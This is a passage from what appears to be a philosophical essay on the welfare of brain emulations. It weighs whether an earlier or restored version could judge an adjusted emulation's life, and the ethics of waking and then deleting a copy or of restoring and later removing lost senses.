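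Either version could misjudge those years. The earlier one would not have lived through them, so it might imagine the first day and forget how much people can adapt. The restored one might misremember them, as former colostomy patients may have done. If both agreed with the adjusted emulation that its life had been good, that would be fairly strong evidence. If they disagreed, operators could learn more by running a copy in the same conditions without the adjustment, but they might be keeping someone in misery just to make a comparison.

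Asking the earlier version also raises an ethical problem. Waking it while the later one is still running would create a second person, who might well want to go on living. Deleting that person after getting an answer would be what Bradley and Saad call wrongful destruction. Restoring the existing emulation's senses avoids this problem, but removing them afterwards would repeat the original loss, perhaps for someone who had got over it. Operators should therefore restore the senses only if they are prepared to leave them connected for as long as the emulation wants them. If they can do that, they have a good reason to offer the senses whether or not the emulation was truly content without them.
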